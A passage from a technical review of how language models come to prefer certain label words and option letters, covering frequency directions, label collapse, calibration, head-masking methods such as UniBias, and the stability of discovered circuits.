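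Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, connect these findings through the unembedding matrix. They looked for a single direction in the residual stream that the matrix turns into the log-frequencies of all tokens, and found a good approximation in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. Finding it takes only a linear regression on the matrix and the token counts. If λ is how strongly the final stream points in this direction, the margin between label words a and b is approximately

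$$m \approx \lambda \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} + \text{the part from the rest of the stream}$$

where p is a word's frequency in the training text. If a is ten times as common as b, a λ of 0.5 adds 1.15 nats in favour of a, and a λ of 0.1 adds 0.23.

The direction is fixed, but any head or feed-forward vector can change λ by writing along it. The output layer and the feed-forward layers could therefore both contribute to the bias, with the output layer supplying the frequencies and the feed-forward layers setting how much weight they get.

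On Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the text went on. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the words, and rose again when they switched to a different article halfway through. If classification prompts behave similarly, frequency should matter most in short zero-shot prompts and less once there are demonstrations.

Experiments that change the influence of frequency have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues found that lowering λ improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's performance on maths word problems, while raising it made performance worse. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) removed a frequency direction from Llama 3 8B while it counted letters, decoded ciphers and formed acronyms, and saw no significant improvement. Lightly fine-tuning selected layers worked much better.

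The errors in those tasks suggest why. When counting, the model preferred multiples of ten, and in one cipher it worked out the letters of "infidel" correctly but answered "infield". A model's preference among plausible answers can differ from how common the words are overall, and the same may be true of label words.

Some token preferences exist before training. *The Direction of Ignorance* reports that the frequency direction is absent from untrained models, but *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that randomly initialised GPT-2 and Llama-2 architectures strongly prefer certain tokens. Training could change these preferences completely, but they show that a model can prefer a word without having learned that it is common.

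### Label collapse in five models

In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested the frequency explanation directly on label words. They used two models that write from left to right (Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base) and three diffusion models that fill in masked tokens over several passes (LLaDA-8B-Base, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and iLLaDA-8B-Base). The models classified film reviews from SST-2 and statements from XSTest, a safety dataset.

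The experiments used 20 pairs of label words. Ten pairs were labels for the same film reviews, with "fast" and "slow", for example, standing for positive and negative. The demonstrations had equal numbers of each label, or one extra example of one label when the total was odd. By the main measure, a model had collapsed if it gave the same label to at least 80% of a balanced set of 200 queries, with accuracy near chance.

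The choice of label words made a large difference. All five models almost always answered "circle" when the labels were "circle" and "square", but all five remained usable with "strong" and "weak". Only the label words changed across the ten pairs that shared the film reviews, so the differences among those pairs must come from the words.

Guo and Yuan then checked what predicts the direction of a collapse. They measured each model's label preference twice, once with the query but no demonstrations and once with only the answer slot.

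| Predictor | Collapsed cases | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot margin | 45 | 33 (73%) |
| Zero-shot margin, where larger than 1 nat | 29 | 24 (83%) |
| Margin in a prompt with only the answer slot | 37 | 28 (76%) |
| Frequency in text, where one word is at least 2.5 times as common | 14 | 7 (50%) |

Word frequency was no better than chance at predicting which label word the model preferred. This is still consistent with a frequency direction, because even an empty answer slot provides context. After "Answer:", a model assigns higher probability to words that often follow it, which may not be the most common words overall.

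With eight demonstrations in alternating order, 48 of the 52 clear collapses were towards the first word of the pair, such as "fast" rather than "slow". A rule that always chose the first word would therefore be right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the zero-shot margin, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of cases.

In these prompts, the first word was also the label of the first demonstration, and the second word was the label of the last one. A preference for the first label, or a push against the last, could therefore look like a preference for the first word itself. Qwen3-4B's brake heads push against the last label when there are six demonstrations.

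Three more word pairs that Guo and Yuan added later help to separate these explanations. When the labels were "new" and "old", four of the five models collapsed towards "old", and when they were "moral" and "immoral", four collapsed towards "immoral". The zero-shot margin correctly predicted the direction in seven of the nine cases of collapse, whereas always predicting the first word would have been right at most once. This is better evidence for a preference that precedes the demonstrations, though the nine cases come from very few word pairs.

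Demonstrations can also reverse the preference. LLaDA-Base favoured "moral" without any, but after thirty demonstrations it favoured "immoral" by 8.62 nats. In a separate test with four news topics, models collapsed to the word they had preferred without demonstrations in only 33% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

### What late layers reveal about the location

To find where the preference arises, Guo and Yuan applied the logit lens to every layer of three models, using ten word pairs and eight demonstrations. In Llama-3 and iLLaDA, the average margin stayed near zero through the middle layers and grew only near the end, peaking between layers 29 and 32. In LLaDA-Base, some pairs behaved similarly, but four, including "circle" and "square", already had a large margin at layer 0, before any attention or feed-forward layer.

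The logit lens applies the same unembedding matrix at every layer, so the matrix alone cannot explain why the margin appears late, although Guo and Yuan read the late rise as pointing to the output projection. The last layers must add a vector that the matrix turns into a preference, and that vector could come from a head or a feed-forward layer. Masking the late heads and the late feed-forward layers separately would show which matters more.

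The large margins at layer 0 are easier to trace, because at that layer the stream at the answer position holds only the mask token's embedding, which is the same for every query. However, the logit lens rescales the stream, so even a small embedding can produce a large margin. Later layers add much more to the stream, so the embedding may have little effect on the final answer.

The choice of lens may matter too. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applied a tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer, to four models, including Llama-2 7B. It reports an effect of token frequency in the early layers during ordinary text prediction. Because that effect applies to all words, it is compatible with a preference between two label words that appears in later layers.

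### One offset for every query

Guo and Yuan also tried to undo the collapse by correcting the output scores. The most successful correction, batch calibration, subtracts the average margin across all test queries from each query's margin. With eight demonstrations, it restored balance in all 45 collapsed conditions and accuracy in 36 of them.

The perfect score for balance means little, because subtracting the average margin almost guarantees it. Suppose a model gives every positive review a margin of 6.2 nats and every negative review a margin of 5.4. It answers "positive" every time, but subtracting the average of 5.8 leaves +0.4 and −0.4, which makes every answer correct. If the model instead assigns 6.2 and 5.4 at random, the subtraction still makes half of its answers "positive", but only half of its answers are correct.

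In the 36 conditions where the subtraction restored accuracy, the models still separated the two classes, but a large b(C) had hidden the separation. In the other nine, Guo and Yuan found no information about the query in the margins after the subtraction.

An offset does not show where in the model the bias arises, however. A constant offset of 5.8 nats has the same effect on the answers whether it comes from a feed-forward vector, a head that always attends to the template, or the output layer. Guo and Yuan acknowledge that their evidence for a preference in the label tokens themselves is observational.

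Subtracting each query's own zero-shot margin, a weaker correction, repaired only 4 of the 45 collapsed conditions. Another weaker correction, which keeps the demonstrations and measures the offset on content-free queries such as "N/A", repaired 16. The vanilla preference often has the right direction but is usually too small to account for the collapse, so the demonstrations must add to it.

How much demonstrations add to the bias depends on the model. Without demonstrations, LLaDA-Base and iLLaDA had similar preferences for "positive" over "negative", with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.70. With demonstrations, LLaDA-Base collapsed to predicting "positive", with about 51% accuracy, while iLLaDA's predictions stayed balanced, with 87% to 96% accuracy.

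### Word meaning is a different kind of preference

Some of what a model brings to a prompt is useful knowledge rather than bias. If the labels are "animal" and "food", the model should favour "animal" for a sentence about a dog, even without demonstrations. Gao and Gao measured this effect by writing each prompt with the natural labels and again with the two labels swapped. In the swapped version, the demonstrations label sentences about animals "food", so the correct answer for the sentence about the dog is "food".

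If M is the average margin of the correct label over the other one, the two versions give

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{exchanged}}}{2} \qquad\quad P = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}$$

R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the label words. In Qwen3-4B, the margin was 5.40 nats with the original labels and 0.35 nats with the labels exchanged, so R was about 2.9 nats and P about 2.5. Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B had similar values. Exchanging the labels nearly cancels the margin in models of this size because R and P are nearly equal and then have opposite signs.

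P depends on the query, so it is not vanilla label bias. Suppose a model also prefers "animal" to "food" by 0.6 nats for every sentence. With R at 2.9 and P at 2.5, the margins of the correct label would be as follows.

| Query | Natural labels | Exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|
| About an animal | 2.9 + 2.5 + 0.6 = 6.0 | 2.9 − 2.5 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| About food | 2.9 + 2.5 − 0.6 = 4.8 | 2.9 − 2.5 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
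| Average | 5.4 | 0.4 |

The fixed preference cancels out of both averages, so removing it would not change R or P. Measuring it requires comparing the two kinds of query. With natural labels, half the difference between their margins is (6.0 − 4.8)/2 = 0.6.

Gao and Gao also removed all the feed-forward layers except a few late ones in the circuit they had identified. This reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels but by only 1.1 with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar". The difference of 2.7 nats is close to P, which fits their conclusion that the meaning of the label words enters outside the circuit, much of it through the removed layers.

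The loss is larger with natural labels partly because the intact margin is larger. Qwen3-4B's intact margin is 5.40 nats with natural labels and 1.62 with symbols, and each falls by about 70%. Removing so many layers may simply damage the model's understanding of the text, rather than remove only the word-meaning part. Repeating the removal with exchanged labels would help to separate these two explanations, because losing only the word-meaning part would raise the exchanged margin, while general damage would also shrink R.

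Attention heads also affect the word-meaning part. In four sizes of Qwen3, Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time and found some whose removal increased P. The individual increases added up to 1.7 nats in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 4.0 nats in the 8-billion-parameter model. Between those sizes, P fell from slightly more than R to 73% of R, so the larger models followed the demonstrations more closely when the labels contradicted the words' meaning.

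## Preference for an option letter in multiple-choice questions

Option letters such as "A" and "B" have no meaning of their own, so a preference for one of them, unlike a preference for "animal" over "food", cannot reflect knowledge of the subject. Option A almost always comes first, so a model that answers "A" too often may favour the letter, the first position or both.

### Separating the letter from the position

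Suppose a question has two options with texts X and Y. X fits the question better by c nats, the model favours the first-listed option by p, and it favours the letter "A" by q. If these effects add up, rearranging the texts and letters gives four margins. The last column uses c = 1, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2.

| First option | Second option | Margin for the first option | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. X | B. Y | c + p + q | 1.8 |
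| A. Y | B. X | −c + p + q | −0.2 |
| B. X | A. Y | c + p − q | 1.4 |
| B. Y | A. X | −c + p − q | −0.6 |

Averaging the upper two rows, which differ only in the order of the texts, cancels c and leaves a bias of 0.8 nats. Because "A" comes first in both rows, this bias could come from the letter or from its position. With the letters reversed, the average is 0.4 nats. p is half the sum of the two averages, and q is half their difference.

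Another version of the test replaces the letters with other labels, such as digits. If the model still prefers the same position, the preference does not depend on the token "A". It could still be a preference for whichever label begins a series, because "1" begins one too. Presenting the labels out of their usual order rules out this explanation if the preference for the position remains.

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) replaced the option labels on 400 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. The models saw the four options without the question, which probably leaves more room for bias than a normal test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. The labels mattered more for the last option, which the model chose 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% of the time, respectively.

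Ovcharov concludes that the bias comes mainly from an option's position and to a lesser extent from its label. This conflicts with the earlier finding of Zheng and colleagues, who traced selection bias in 20 models mainly to the letter tokens.

The preferred option also differs between models. On 8,128 questions from the same exam, again with the question hidden, Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" 92% of the time and Ministral 8B 2% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose "B" 59% of the time, while GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro spread their answers fairly evenly.

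A model can also prefer a position and still use the content. Ovcharov moved the correct option through all four positions. If a model ignored the texts, its accuracy for each position would equal how often it chose that position, so the four accuracies would add up to 100%. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12% when the correct option was first to 65% when it was last, but the four accuracies added up to 143%.

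*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* gives further evidence from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with reinforcement learning to give the same answer in every arrangement. On JudgeBench, where the model picks the better of two responses, it made the same choice in 79.0% of pairs when only the labels changed and in 45.5% when only the order changed. Changing the order also reduced consistency more than changing the labels did on five of the other six benchmarks, though the difference was often only a few points. These figures describe the bias that remained after training, which may differ from the original bias.

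### A letter preference and a position preference in Llama-2 7B

Zhou and colleagues found possible sources of both preferences in Llama-2 7B, using four-option school science questions from ARC and no demonstrations. The feed-forward vectors favoured "A", much as other vectors favour "positive" in sentiment prompts. An attention head consistently favoured the first option, whichever answer was correct, even after the researchers reordered the options.

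Moving the labels should distinguish the effect of the feed-forward vectors from that of the attention head, as with copying heads in few-shot prompts. If "B" came first, the vectors would still favour "A", but a head that copies the first option's label would favour "B". Reordering the options therefore supports the view that the head responds to position only if the letters moved with the texts. If "A" stayed first, a head that attends to the letter "A" would give the same result.

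Zhou and colleagues also masked the two kinds of component separately, this time with demonstrations in the prompt. The table gives accuracy for Llama-2 7B on ARC and on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Components masked | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.90% | 41.73% |
| Feed-forward vectors | 51.92% | 42.62% |
| Attention heads | 53.00% | 44.67% |
| Both | 53.10% | 44.83% |

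Masking the attention heads accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. This does not show that the heads are the main source of selection bias, because masking them may also have removed recency bias, which the demonstrations can add. In Llama-2 13B, masking both the heads and the feed-forward vectors raised accuracy by only 0.27 points on ARC and 0.02 on MMLU.

### Heads that copy option letters

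To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the right option and then produce its label. Attention heads like those that copy labels in few-shot prompts could plausibly perform the second step, and they could also turn a preference for an option's position into a preference for its letter.

In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads in models that answer questions about images. They selected heads that consistently attended strongly to the option labels and measured the gap between the two highest attention weights on those labels. They compared this gap with accuracy for several kinds of label.

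On the dataset used to select the heads, lowercase letters had an average gap of 0.651 and an accuracy of 80.1%, while Roman numerals had 0.499 and 74.3%. Across five kinds of label, the gap and accuracy correlated at 0.93. The correlation was similar for the same heads on a second dataset, but with only four kinds of label. Neither correlation shows that the heads cause the difference in accuracy, though masking them could test this. The results also concern how reliably a model selects an option, rather than which option it favours.

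Tokenization gives some indirect evidence that models copy the option letter from the prompt. In formats such as "(A)", some tokenizers merge the bracket and the letter into one token, "(A", which leaves no separate "A" to copy. Rosenthal and colleagues found that this merging reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 43% on average. Qwen2.5-VL was unaffected, so not every model depends on a separate letter token.

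### Vectors that favour "A" in GPT-2

In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) looked for the source of a strong preference for "A" in four sizes of GPT-2. They used five sets of questions in which "A" was never correct. Depending on the set, GPT2-Large still answered "A" on 97.6% to 100% of the questions, and GPT2-Small on 32% to 63%.

They kept the questions that each model had answered with "A" and applied the logit lens to each feed-forward layer's output at the last position. Their score was the logit of "A" minus the logit of the correct letter. It was highest in late layers, such as layer 9 of 12 in GPT2-Small and layer 34 of 36 in GPT2-Large, counting from 0. In the last one or two layers, the correct letter had a higher logit than "A", but not by enough to change the answer.

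Within the high-scoring layers, Li and Gao ranked the feed-forward vectors by size:

$$|m_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

They took the ten largest and kept those whose weighted output favoured "A" over the correct letter by more than 4. Unlike the UniBias score for feed-forward vectors, this procedure accounts for the size and sign of the coefficient.

In GPT2-Large, vector 1541 of layer 34 met these conditions every time. The tokens it promotes most include "A" and "An". The main vector in GPT2-Medium promotes "a", "an", "another" and "something". The preference for the option letter may therefore come partly from the indefinite article, since a capital "A" can be either the option letter or the article. Such a preference would apply to the letter "A" in any position.

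Li and Gao scored the attention heads by the same difference in logits. In GPT2-Small, heads 8.1 and 10.8 stood out, and in one example both attended more to "A" than to "B". Because "A" was always first, the heads could have been responding to either the letter or its position. The formula normalises each head's output separately, which discards the output's size, so a head with almost no output can score as high as one with a large effect.

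To change the answers, they edited one feed-forward vector at a time:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - u_A + 8\,u_{\text{other}}$$

Here u_A is the unembedding column for "A", and u_other is the column for another option letter. After vector 1853 in layer 9 was edited, GPT2-Small scored 100% on all five sets, including ARC.

The edit could not have given a model with 124 million parameters the knowledge to answer every question. A fixed edit could move the model away from "A", but could not make it choose correctly among "B", "C" and "D". The symbol for the other letter stands for the correct one elsewhere in the paper's formulas, so the edit probably added the correct letter's direction for each question. If so, the accuracy shows that the edited vector can override the model's answer, but not that the original vector caused the bias.

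Accuracy also depended heavily on the size of the added term. For another vector in GPT2-Small, lowering that term's multiplier from 8 to 5 reduced accuracy on a two-option task from 44.6% to 1.2%, although the edit still subtracted the same amount of "A". Setting the original vector to zero would better test its role.

The intervention on heads also used the correct answer, since Li and Gao swapped what a head took from the position of "A" with what it took from the position of the correct letter. Doing this to head 18.12 in GPT2-Medium corrected over 90% of answers on the two-option task, but only about a quarter on ARC and under 2% on a task with five options. The two heads they changed in GPT2-XL had little effect, so changing a single head usually did not reverse the answer, even when the intervention used the correct letter.

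### Pruning the output matrix

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, looked for the bias in the step where the model turns its final residual stream into scores. They put the options of 32 questions in every possible order. For each question, they took the average internal vector over the orders the model got wrong and subtracted the average over the orders it got right. The average of these differences across the questions, d, is meant to represent selection bias.

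In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference vector d was longest in the final layers, so the researchers focused on the unembedding matrix. But the norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a longer d in the final layers does not show that the bias begins there.

They scored each dimension i of the stream by

$$S_i = d_i \sum_j W_{ij}$$

where W_ij is the weight from dimension i to token j, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. They then set the highest-scoring rows of the matrix to zero, 32 rows in Llama-3 and Mistral 7B and 128 in Bloomz 7B. This removes whatever any head or feed-forward vector writes in those dimensions, so it does not identify the component that produced the bias.

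The score is also poorly suited to its purpose, because S_i measures a shift shared by all tokens' logits, which doesn't change the probabilities. A dimension that raises the logit of "A" by 1, lowers that of "B" by 1 and affects no others would score zero. The ranking may still find some useful rows, because a large d_i can also produce a high score.

The table gives accuracy on ARC, with the relative standard deviation of accuracy across the options (RSD) in brackets. Choi and colleagues also tested adding an "I don't know" option to the prompt without letting the model choose it.

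| Model | Unchanged | Rows pruned | Option added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 52.3% (0.56) | 56.7% (0.43) | 60.7% (0.36) | 65.3% (0.26) |
| Bloomz 7B | 43.9% (0.46) | 46.8% (0.35) | 48.9% (0.59) | 48.8% (0.21) |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% (0.16) | 67.2% (0.16) | 69.8% (0.11) | 69.5% (0.11) |

Pruning reduced the imbalance in Llama-3, which favoured "D", and in Bloomz, which favoured "A". It had almost no effect on the imbalance in Mistral, the least biased of the three. In all three models, adding the option raised accuracy more than pruning did.

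A difference vector computed on one set of questions also worked on another. The vector computed on ARC reduced the imbalance in Llama-3's answers to CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by 36%, compared with 22% for the vector computed on CommonsenseQA itself.

### UniBias on newer models

The paper on permutation-aware GRPO also tests UniBias on three newer models. The comparison is independent of Zhou and colleagues, but the paper proposes a rival method. The first four benchmarks below ask a model to judge two responses, and the other three are multiple-choice tests.

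The table shows consistency before and after UniBias. For judging tasks, this is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the same response in both orders. For multiple-choice questions, it is the share of the 24 possible option orders that produce the model's most common answer, averaged over questions.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2 → 59.4 | 56.3 → 52.7 | 83.4 → 85.6 |
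| JudgeBench | 34.8 → 23.0 | 45.5 → 26.1 | 62.1 → 64.0 |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6 → 65.6 | 70.2 → 55.4 | 85.1 → 91.1 |
| RewardBench | 31.5 → 64.4 | 73.8 → 45.9 | 84.3 → 85.9 |
| GPQA | 40.0 → 56.1 | 48.2 → 54.3 | 59.9 → 68.9 |
| ARC | 82.5 → 90.0 | 94.7 → 94.1 | 97.2 → 95.8 |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9 → 76.5 | 79.6 → 81.0 | 86.0 → 89.3 |

UniBias made Llama more consistent on six of the seven benchmarks and more accurate on all seven. On ARC, for example, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 80.4%. Accuracy alone can mislead, however. On JudgeBench, it rose from 35.0% to 50.2%, but a judge that always picked the first response would also score 50% across both orders. After masking, Llama made the same choice in both orders for only 23% of pairs.

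The results for Qwen3-8B were much worse, with lower consistency on all four judging tasks. PriDe estimates the model's preference for each option letter and removes it from the output probabilities. It gave higher consistency than UniBias on six of the seven benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, while UniBias did better on six of seven for Llama.

The rival training method raised Llama's consistency on MT-Bench from 25.2% to 88.0%, but only the second figure was measured with step-by-step reasoning. Without reasoning, the trained model reached 85.5%, well above UniBias. The untrained model reached 68.2% with reasoning, also above UniBias, but UniBias did better than reasoning alone on all three multiple-choice tests.

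The paper does not explain why masking harmed Qwen3-8B. On RewardBench, the model's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 66.6% as its verdicts became less consistent. The mask must have made the model's choices depend more on the order of the responses, less on their content, or both. The UniBias threshold search could miss either problem, because it checks only whether the average label scores are even. A model that favours the first response on half of the pairs and the second on the other half can have even averages and still change its verdict whenever the order changes.

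## Whether the same components are found when the examples change

UniBias repeats its search for every new set of demonstrations. If the search returned the same heads and vectors each time, a researcher could find them once and mask them in every prompt. Otherwise, each list would apply to only one prompt.

### Five runs of the search

Zhou and colleagues ran the method five times with different demonstrations and counted how often it flagged each head and feed-forward vector. Within one dataset, it flagged several components repeatedly. It also flagged some components in both ARC and MMLU, and some in different kinds of tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest there may be "global" biased components, which one could mask for many tasks and prompts.

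Each run used a new support set as well as new demonstrations, so the grid search could settle on different thresholds. A head with a variation score of 0.09 passes a threshold of 0.10 and fails one of 0.08, so it can drop off the list even if its behavior hasn't changed. High counts are therefore easier to interpret than low ones. A head found in all five runs was selected despite these changes, but a head found in only two may have been missed in the others because of the demonstrations, the support set or the thresholds. Repeating the runs with the support set and thresholds fixed would isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

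Some of the repetition is automatic for feed-forward vectors, because a vector's label logits depend only on the model's weights and the label words. Its relatedness and bias scores are therefore the same in every run on a dataset, and only its coefficients and the thresholds can change. A head's scores all depend on its output on a particular prompt, so finding the same head repeatedly is better evidence of stability than finding the same vector repeatedly.

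Zhou and colleagues describe ARC and MMLU as similar reasoning tasks, but the two datasets also use the same prompt template and the same four option letters. That alone could explain their overlap, since a vector that favours "A" could be found in both. Labelling one dataset's options with digits instead would show how much of the overlap depends on the letters.

Five runs also give only a rough estimate of how often UniBias would flag a given component with new demonstrations. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 48% to 100% for a head flagged in all five runs and 15% to 95% for a head flagged in three.

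### Masking the eight recurrent heads

From these counts, Zhou and colleagues chose eight heads of Llama-2 7B that UniBias often flagged: 16.11, 16.29, 18.1, 18.31, 19.10, 19.14, 19.21 and 25.21. They masked these eight for every prompt, without repeating the search, and tested the model on six tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five sets of demonstrations, with standard deviations in brackets.

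| Task | No mask | Eight common heads masked | Full UniBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 87.22 (6.03) | 94.32 (0.60) | 94.54 (0.62) |
| MR (film reviews) | 89.37 (1.83) | 92.43 (0.09) | 92.19 (0.37) |
| TREC (types of question) | 72.92 (12.42) | 77.60 (4.75) | 80.80 (3.17) |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 41.73 (2.25) | 44.20 (1.14) | 44.83 (0.24) |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 66.21 (7.30) | 67.37 (4.60) | 67.65 (6.44) |
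| COPA (cause and effect) | 67.60 (2.30) | 68.00 (2.87) | 69.00 (2.74) |
| Average | 70.84 | 73.98 | 74.84 |

The fixed list gained 3.14 points, compared with 4.00 for the full method. The full method also masks feed-forward vectors, so a closer comparison is masking only the heads that UniBias chose for each prompt. That averaged 74.54 on the same tasks, about half a point above the fixed list, and nearly all of the difference came from TREC. TREC has six labels, more than any of the other tasks, and may depend more on heads that are not on the fixed list.

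Masking the eight heads also made results vary less between sets of demonstrations on every task except COPA. On SST-2, the standard deviation fell from 6.03 to 0.60. This is more direct evidence of stability than the counts, because masking the same eight heads helped whichever demonstrations the prompt contained.

However, the gains were uneven, with SST-2 and TREC accounting for over 60% of the total. COPA has 100 test questions, so a gain of 0.40 points is two more correct answers over all five runs. SST-2 and MR are both collections of film reviews with the same template and label words, so the six tasks are less varied than six unrelated tasks would be.

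The test was also not fully independent of the selection, since MMLU contributed to the counts and was one of the six test tasks. Zhou and colleagues did not mask eight other heads for comparison. Masking random heads would probably not have given the same gain, because random masks slightly reduced performance in the newer models that Jiao and colleagues tested. But masking eight random heads from the same layers of Llama-2 7B would have been a better control.

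### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two random sets of k heads from a pool of N share k²/N heads on average. For sets of eight from the 1,024 heads of Llama-2 7B, that is 64/1,024, or about 0.06. If five runs each flagged eight heads at random, the expected number of heads flagged in three or more runs would be about 0.005.

Heads drawn from the whole model are too easy a comparison, because almost any repetition looks impressive against them. UniBias can flag only heads with suitable label logits, and these are probably not spread evenly over the layers. None of the eight common heads is in the first half of the model, and seven are in layers 16 to 19.

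A fairer baseline keeps the number of heads in each layer the same. The eight include two heads from layer 16, two from layer 18, three from layer 19 and one from layer 25, and each layer has 32 heads. Two random lists with this make-up would share

$$\frac{2^2 + 2^2 + 3^2 + 1^2}{32} = 0.56$$

heads on average, nine times as many as before.

Matching the label logits as well would raise the figure further. Suppose only 64 heads have label logits large and uneven enough to pass the first two tests. Two random sets of eight from this pool would share one head on average. Over five runs, about one head would be flagged three or more times by chance, but the expected number flagged all five times would be only 0.002. With a pool of that size, chance could easily explain a head with three flags but would be unlikely to produce one with five.

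The effect of removing selected heads should be compared with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. In Qwen3-4B, for example, Gao and Gao found that removing six of the middle-layer heads that write each demonstration's class had no more effect than removing six random heads from those layers.

Some heads may also stand out in almost any search. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked for heads that support step-by-step reasoning in Qwen2.5-0.5B. As a control, they replaced the heads' outputs with random activations, ranked the heads by how the model responded, and then set the top-ranked ones to zero. Accuracy on 32 maths problems fell from 66% to 13% with one ranking measure and to 28% with another. Setting randomly chosen heads to zero reduced it only to 38%.

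The gap between 28% and 38% is only three problems, but the result for the other measure is clearer. Dura and colleagues suggest that such a ranking can pick out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Similarly, heads with unusually large outputs might pass the UniBias tests on many prompts without being the main source of the bias.

### The same head pushing in opposite directions

A frequency count records how often UniBias flagged each head, but not which label the head favoured, so a recency head such as 16.29 would count the same whichever label came last.

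In this invented example, UniBias flags the same three heads in all five runs. The last demonstration is positive in runs 1, 3 and 4 and negative in runs 2 and 5.

| Head | Push towards "positive" in each run | Times flagged | Times towards "positive" | Times towards the last label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference | +0.8, +0.8, +0.8, +0.8, +0.8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Copies the last label | +0.8, −0.8, +0.8, +0.8, −0.8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
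| Depends on something else in the prompt | +0.8, +0.8, −0.8, +0.8, −0.8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

All three heads have perfect counts, although the third has no consistent bias toward either a word or a position. If every prompt had ended with a positive review, the first two heads would have had identical records.

Direction matters less for masking, because a mask removes a head's push whichever way it points, so a fixed list can work on prompts that are biased towards different labels. By contrast, a fixed correction that subtracts 0.8 from the margin would cancel the second head's push when the last label is positive, but double its effect when the last label is negative.

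To compare tasks, the direction has to be defined by something they share. "Towards 'positive'" has no meaning in a prompt with the labels "yes" and "no", but "towards the last label" and "towards the most frequent label" apply to both. Counts recorded this way could show that a head has the same role in two tasks, whereas being flagged in both tasks shows only that the head passed the same tests.

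Five runs provide even less evidence about which label a head pushes towards than about which heads are involved. A head that pushes towards one of two labels at random in each run has a one in sixteen chance of pushing towards the same label in all five. Among eight such heads, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look consistent. Running every set of demonstrations in both orders would help, because the two runs in each pair would differ only in order.

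### Stability when the data or wording changes

Research on other behaviours has measured stability with more runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. Their circuits consist of edges, connections that carry one component's output to another. The behaviours were choosing the right name in a short story, matching a verb to its noun, and completing a date with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

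They made 100 versions of each dataset by drawing examples from it with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each version. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average index was 0.56 for resampled data, 0.79 for new datasets of the same kind and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. An index of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share 72% of their edges.

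Surprisingly, entirely new examples changed the circuits less than resampling did. This may be because a resampled dataset repeats some examples and omits about 37% of the originals, so it contains less distinct data. The average for paraphrases also excludes the verb task, so the averages do not cover quite the same behaviours.

Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to the scores of individual edges. In GPT-2 small, they measured each edge's exact effect for each input, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averages over a limited dataset are therefore noisy, and applying a cut-off can turn small differences between them into different circuits.

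UniBias does not use this approximation, but it does average over a small sample and apply cut-offs. Changing its support set is similar to resampling the data. Changing the demonstrations is different because it alters the text before every query, so the index for resampled data does not measure how stable a component is across demonstrations.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should have an average index of at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples to be called stable. This is a strict standard for short lists. Two lists of eight heads that share seven have an index of 7/9, or 0.78, so two lists of that length reach 0.8 only if they are identical.

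The UniBias frequency counts are enough to calculate the average overlap between runs. If a component has f flags in five runs, it appears in both lists for f(f − 1)/2 of the ten pairs of runs, so the average number of shared components is

$$\sum_{\text{components}} \frac{f(f-1)}{20}$$

Suppose that each of five runs flags eight heads, of which four come up every time and four are new in each run. The average overlap is four heads, far more than any of the chance baselines above, but the Jaccard index is only 4/12, or 0.33, because half of each list changes. The four stable heads would stand out in a plot of the counts, although 20 of the 24 heads plotted came up only once. A researcher who wants a list to reuse needs the four stable heads, while one who wants to explain a particular prompt needs all eight.

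*Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that the discovered circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

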